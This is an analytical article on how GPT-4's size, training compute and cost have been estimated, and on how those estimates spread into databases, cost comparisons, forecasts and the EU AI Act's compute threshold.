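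The paper describes most of these sizes as estimates. It also gives a figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, about which Microsoft's medical researchers had no obvious inside knowledge. Its 1.76 trillion figure for GPT-4 is exactly the total that the press had calculated from Hotz's podcast remarks, eight times 220 billion, whereas the components in the SemiAnalysis report add up to 1.83 trillion. The paper's number is therefore almost certainly the old rumour and adds nothing to the evidence.

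Such estimates can differ widely. In July 2026 Patel put GPT-4o at about 600 billion parameters, three times the number in the paper.

### Claims that others could check

One of the report's minor claims, that OpenAI had used YouTube videos with automatic transcripts, was easier to test than its main figures. In April 2024 The New York Times reported, from its own sources, that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos with its speech-recognition system and used the text to train GPT-4. This is the closest thing to independent confirmation of any detail in the report, although Patel and Wong had placed the videos in the later training on images. The Times's account is little help in checking the figure of 13 trillion tokens, because a million hours of speech at an ordinary speaking rate is roughly 12 billion tokens, or 0.1% of that total.

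Patel and Wong also expected OpenAI to train its next model on images from the start and to make it work with audio. OpenAI described GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as a single model trained across text, images and audio. Nobody outside OpenAI had seen the product when they made this good prediction, which suggests that SemiAnalysis had sources who knew OpenAI's plans, but those sources may not have known GPT-4's parameter count.

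The forecast that rivals would soon match GPT-4 was also right. By 8 March 2024, eight months after the report, Willison counted four models in GPT-4's class: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5. There had been none a month earlier. Patel and Wong had named all the companies behind these models except Mistral. But Hotz and others had expected the same, and the forecast required no knowledge of how OpenAI had built GPT-4.

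SemiAnalysis's forecast for Google was less accurate. In the August 2023 article that Altman mocked, the company wrote that Google was on course to exceed GPT-4's training compute fivefold by the end of that year. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that Google's largest model, Gemini Ultra, had used compute of "similar magnitude or even higher" compared with GPT-4, but had not unlocked new capabilities.

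Compute totals published by some rival developers also provide a rough check on GPT-4's compute that doesn't depend on the report. Inflection-2, trained with about 10^25 FLOP, was clearly behind GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in November 2023. Meta's Llama 3 405B, a dense model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was roughly level with GPT-4 in July 2024. A figure of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 fits between the two. The check is loose because the later developers had better data and methods, and because an MoE model needs less compute than a dense one of the same quality. It makes 10^24 or 10^26 hard to believe, but it is too imprecise to separate 2 × 10^25 from 4 × 10^25.

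### What OpenAI published in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released its first new measurements of GPT-4's training in more than three years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies compare their models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text before any fine-tuning. He acknowledged that the measurements would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all the models on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training.

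GPT-4's loss is about 0.91 and GPT-3.5's is about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. At these losses, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-3.5 about 37%.

These numbers do not show how much compute OpenAI used. The chart plots loss against date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for "the same plot with training FLOPs" on the horizontal axis. In principle, one could convert loss into compute with a curve like the one in OpenAI's 2023 technical report, but OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 on that curve and never published the scale. GPT-3.5 cannot be used to work out the scale either, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute.

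The losses do support SemiAnalysis's account of GPT-4's successors. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, though OpenAI released it nearly three years later. In June 2024 Patel and Nishball had written that OpenAI was putting most of its extra compute into smaller models that were cheaper to run. Patel, in *System Design for Next-Gen Frontier Models*, described GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as smaller models trained for longer, with similar quality. Such models would have about the loss that OpenAI reported.

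With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and Zvi noted a concern that the scores may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, so the later models were better than their scores suggest.

Outsiders can no longer test GPT-4, because OpenAI removed it from its API in October 2026. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that carefully chosen requests could recover the width of an OpenAI model's internal layers, one of the dimensions that determine its number of parameters. OpenAI then restricted the features that made the method work, and nobody has published a width for GPT-4. The lawsuits over OpenAI's training data do not appear to have revealed GPT-4's size or compute either. Unless OpenAI or a former employee discloses these figures, the remaining evidence is what people recorded while the model was in use.

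## How the estimate came to be used in databases, cost figures and forecasts, 2023 to 2026

Much of the later work on GPT-4 takes the model's training compute from Epoch AI's database without citing the report. The database lists 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as SemiAnalysis's 2.15 × 10^25. Cost studies, newspaper graphics and forecasts repeat Epoch's number, often without the warnings that Epoch attached to it.

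### Epoch AI's entry for GPT-4

In its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI says it estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the run, whereas SemiAnalysis appears to have worked from parameters and tokens. Although the methods differ, Epoch's total may not be an independent check on SemiAnalysis's, because Epoch's inputs are second-hand and match the report's. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table whose columns and figures match Epoch's database, lists 25,000 A100s and a dataset of 4.9 trillion words for GPT-4. According to its notes, the word count comes from halving 13 trillion tokens, because OpenAI reportedly trained on its text twice, and multiplying by 0.75 words per token. The notes cite SemiAnalysis as a source and state that OpenAI has not verified the number.

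In June 2024 SemiAnalysis gave a figure of 20,000 chips, which would lower an estimate based on hardware and training duration by a fifth, to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The table still lists 25,000 chips, although it includes models from early 2025. It leaves GPT-4's parameter count blank, although that is the best-known number in the report.

Epoch AI has described the uncertainty of its estimate in several ways that don't agree. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" record, a label that means a 90% interval from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate. For GPT-4, that would be from 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the compute of GPT-3, to 6.5 × 10^26. The notes in *Compute-intensive models* give GPT-4 a much narrower 90% interval, from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. In the list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch labels the same estimate "Low-precision" and uses "Speculative"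 mostly for models with no compute figure.

The narrower interval is more useful. Epoch's label reflects the most uncertain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, so a poor dataset figure can put the whole record in the lowest class. The low end of the wider interval is also hard to reconcile with the compute that rivals needed to match GPT-4.

Some of Epoch AI's other estimates depend on this one. For Inflection-2.5, Epoch took 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and raised it to 10^25 because the model outperformed a predecessor trained with that much. The estimate for Grok-2 draws on statements by its developer, xAI, comparing it with GPT-4 and Grok-3. *Compute-intensive models* rates this estimate "Confident", which should mean accurate within a factor of three, even though it rates the estimate for one of those two models "Speculative". The Grok-3 estimate is better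 supported because it also uses the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Still, a trend line through all these models counts GPT-4 more than once to some extent.

The interactive graph in Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* uses a small question mark to warn readers not to treat speculative figures as precise. The warning does not carry over when someone copies a number into another document.

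### What GPT-4 cost

Published figures for GPT-4's cost range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis's $63 million is the cost of renting GPUs for the final training run at about $1 per GPU-hour. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*, an annual survey of the field, estimated the compute cost at $78 million. Fortune (2024) called this slightly lower than some earlier estimates, though it is higher than SemiAnalysis's.

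The Index's figure probably differs from the report's only in the hourly price. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, describe the method, which Epoch and Stanford developed together. They multiply chip-hours by a historical cloud price, using Microsoft's prices for OpenAI and by default the rate for a three-year commitment. Patel had quoted $1.36 for such a contract in January 2023, and 25,000 chips running for 95 days use 57 million GPU-hours:

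57 million × $1.36 ≈ $78 million

Cottier and colleagues prefer another method, which adds the value the hardware loses during the run to the cost of electricity and gives $40 million for GPT-4. Their published inputs give roughly the same figure. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, and the rest of the server and the network bring that to about $31,000 per chip, or roughly $770 million for 25,000 chips. The method assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, so the cluster would have been worth about $440 million by the spring of 2022. A 95-day run uses up 8% of the remaining value, or about $37 million, and electricity accounts for most of the rest of the estimate.

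Cloud prices gave figures about twice as high on average across the models in the study. In a shorter account, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), the researchers say that rental prices overstate the cost for developers that own their hardware. OpenAI used Microsoft's hardware, so its true cost depends on a private agreement between the two companies. The $40 million estimate is also very uncertain. The study's general error range for this method is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which here means $12 million to $160 million.

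None of these figures includes experiments, failed runs or staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. On that basis, they put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. Hardware made up 47 to 64% of total development costs for the four models they examined, which implies a total of $140 to 190 million for GPT-4. They estimated staff costs more roughly, starting from the 284 contributors that OpenAI listed and assuming that a typical one spent a fifth of their working time on the model.

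The only figure from someone who certainly knew the cost is Sam Altman's. Meyer (2024) reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that Altman "vaguely pegged" it at more than $100 million. If he meant the whole project, the remark fits the report well, since multiplying $63 million by 2.2 gives $139 million. If he meant only the final run, OpenAI would have had to pay more than about $1.75 per GPU-hour for the run Patel and Wong described, which is higher than the rent they assumed.

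*Report on Frontier Model Training*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, gives a higher estimate of half a billion dollars. It counts the full purchase price of the hardware plus the running costs during development, because it estimates how much money a company must raise to build such a model. The evidence included a leak that OpenAI had spent more than $400 million on compute and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. One reader objected that GPT-4 should bear only part of the chips' price because a company can also use them for other models and for serving customers. That is a fair objection to using the figure as GPT-4's cost, but a company still has to raise the money for the chips before it can train the model.

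| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Cottier and colleagues | Lost hardware value and electricity, final run |
| $63 million | Patel and Wong | Rent at about $1 per GPU-hour, final run |
| $78 million | Stanford HAI | Rent at cloud prices, final run |
| $90 million | Cottier and colleagues | Lost hardware value, whole development |
| More than $100 million | Altman, in Meyer | Not specified |
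| $500 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* | Hardware purchase and running costs during development |
| $800 million | Cottier and colleagues | Hardware purchase |

Most of these can be true together, but the last two conflict because both include the full price of the cluster. The Forum estimate assumes the chips make up about 70% of the hardware cost, while Cottier and colleagues' method implies about half.

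The cost figures are also not all independent. The $63 million and $800 million figures assume 25,000 chips, and the $40 million and $78 million figures appear to as well. If SemiAnalysis's later count of 20,000 is right and the run did not last longer than assumed, all four should be about a fifth lower. Only Altman's remark and the leaked spending are separate evidence, and neither is precise enough to show whether $40 million or $78 million is the better estimate for the final run.

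### The comparison with DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.576 million. When DeepSeek became famous the following month, press reports often compared this figure with Altman's $100 million for GPT-4, and some commentators compared it with SemiAnalysis's $63 million estimate.

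The $63 million estimate is more comparable to DeepSeek's figure than Altman's is. Both the estimate and DeepSeek's figure are rental costs at an assumed hourly price, and both exclude earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's also includes fine-tuning, but this took well under 1% of the hours. Altman's figure may cover a whole project, in which case comparing it with DeepSeek's makes the cost gap look larger than it was.

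Even the better comparison needs care, because the $63 million run cost 11 times as much but also used more compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The report's total for GPT-4 is about 6.5 times as large. The remaining factor of 1.7 is DeepSeek's lower cost per operation, on chips a generation newer and with much of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision. DeepSeek's achievement was to train a better model than the original GPT-4 with much less compute, though more than two years after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.

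Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before DeepSeek-V3, is a fairer comparison than GPT-4. *Compute-intensive models* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". DeepSeek's cost advantage over that model was still large, but probably smaller than the comparison with GPT-4 suggested.

### GPT-4 as a unit of measurement

Forecasters often use GPT-4 to make very large numbers easier to imagine. In August 2024 Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, an increase Epoch compared with the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The forecast hardly depends on GPT-4, since Epoch derived it from the likely supply of power, chips and data and from limits on how fast a single run can proceed. Its estimate of power demand starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B,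 for which Meta published the compute and the number of chips. If GPT-4 had used three times as much compute as Epoch thought, the forecast would still be 2 × 10^29 FLOP, but the increase from GPT-4 would be about 3,300-fold.

The estimate of GPT-4's compute matters more when a result is given as a number of GPT-4-scale training runs, because any error in the estimate changes the result by the same factor. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated for Epoch that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. If GPT-4's true compute is three times higher, the data centre can do about eight runs a month, and if it is three times lower, about 69. The figure of 23 is therefore less exact than it looks, though even eight runs a month would be a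 great change from 2022.

An Epoch study of old hardware handled the problem better by using a range. The Decoder reported that Epoch simulated training on a graphics card that AI researchers were using in 2012 and assumed GPT-4's scale was between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

Two widely read forecasts of AI progress also use GPT-4 as a baseline. *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, cites Epoch for a range of 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to Epoch's own interval. It cites SemiAnalysis, JP Morgan and others for a cluster size of about 25,000 A100s. The mention of JP Morgan may come from the forum comment that credited Morgan Stanley's estimate to JP Morgan.

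*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, simply states that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It describes a future model trained with 10^28 FLOP as a thousand times larger than GPT-4, although the ratio is 500 by its own figure. The scenario therefore uses GPT-4 only as a rough marker, and little in it would change if the number were wrong by a factor of two.

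The best-known recent use is a New York Times graphic by Aatish Bhatia, which the magazine Internazionale published in Italian as *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026). It runs from 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1, through 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, to nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra. Bhatia notes that these figures are estimates because the companies do not give details of their training. According to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'Ai?* (2026), the estimates come from Epoch.

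Forecasters can also use cost estimates as a baseline, but the result depends on which kind they choose. *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the cost of GPT-3 at $4 million and GPT-4 at $100 million, a 25-fold increase, and gives a very uncertain $2.5 billion for GPT-5. According to Meyer, the cloud company Lambda had estimated that training GPT-3 cost more than $4.6 million. The report's $63 million for GPT-4 is only about 14 times that figure. But Cottier and colleagues estimated the hardware cost of whole development at $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4, a ratio close to the blog's.

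### What a threefold error would change

Bhatia's last two figures can also be turned into a growth rate. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day of the report by Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. That is 3.47 years. If Astra's compute was 10^27 FLOP, the annual growth was

(10^27 ÷ 2.1 × 10^25)^(1/3.47) ≈ 3.0

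If GPT-4 used three times as much compute as estimated, growth falls to 2.2 times a year, and if it used a third as much, growth rises to 4.2. Epoch's own interval for GPT-4 gives a range of 2.5 to 4.0. The factor of 31 in the "Speculative" label would allow anything from 1.1 to 8.2, which is too wide to be useful.

These differences shift a forecast by years. Starting from Astra, compute would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in mid-2031 if it grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, in spring 2030 at 4.2, and in 2033 at 2.2. Astra's figure is also uncertain, and an error in it would change both the growth rate and the starting point.

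The growth was not steady either. A forecaster who stopped at GPT-5 would have found slower growth than one who stopped at GPT-4.5 or Astra. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* compares only final training runs, however, and OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

The GPT-4 estimate has less effect on growth rates calculated over a longer series of models. Average growth from GPT-1 to Astra depends only on the figures for those two models, so the GPT-4 estimate does not affect it. A trend fitted to dozens of models also depends little on any one of them, as long as the other models' figures are not derived from the GPT-4 estimate.

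### The European Union's threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer then has extra duties, such as assessing those risks and reporting serious incidents. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, only about twice the threshold, and the low end of its interval, 8.2 × 10^24, is below it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about a one in ten chance that GPT-4 falls under the threshold.

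In questions and answers on the AI Act, published after negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, the European Commission said that the 10^25 FLOP threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It expressed uncertainty only about Gemini, although neither OpenAI nor Google had disclosed its model's training compute. Epoch AI also treats GPT-4 as known to exceed the threshold when it uses the model's test scores to search for others above it.

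They are probably right, since Inflection-2 was trained with about 10^25 FLOP and was clearly weaker than GPT-4. The Act also counts cumulative training compute, so the later training on images that Patel and Wong described would add to the total. The question matters little in practice for GPT-4 now that OpenAI has removed the model from its API. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is nearly a hundred times the threshold, according to the estimate in Bhatia's graphic.
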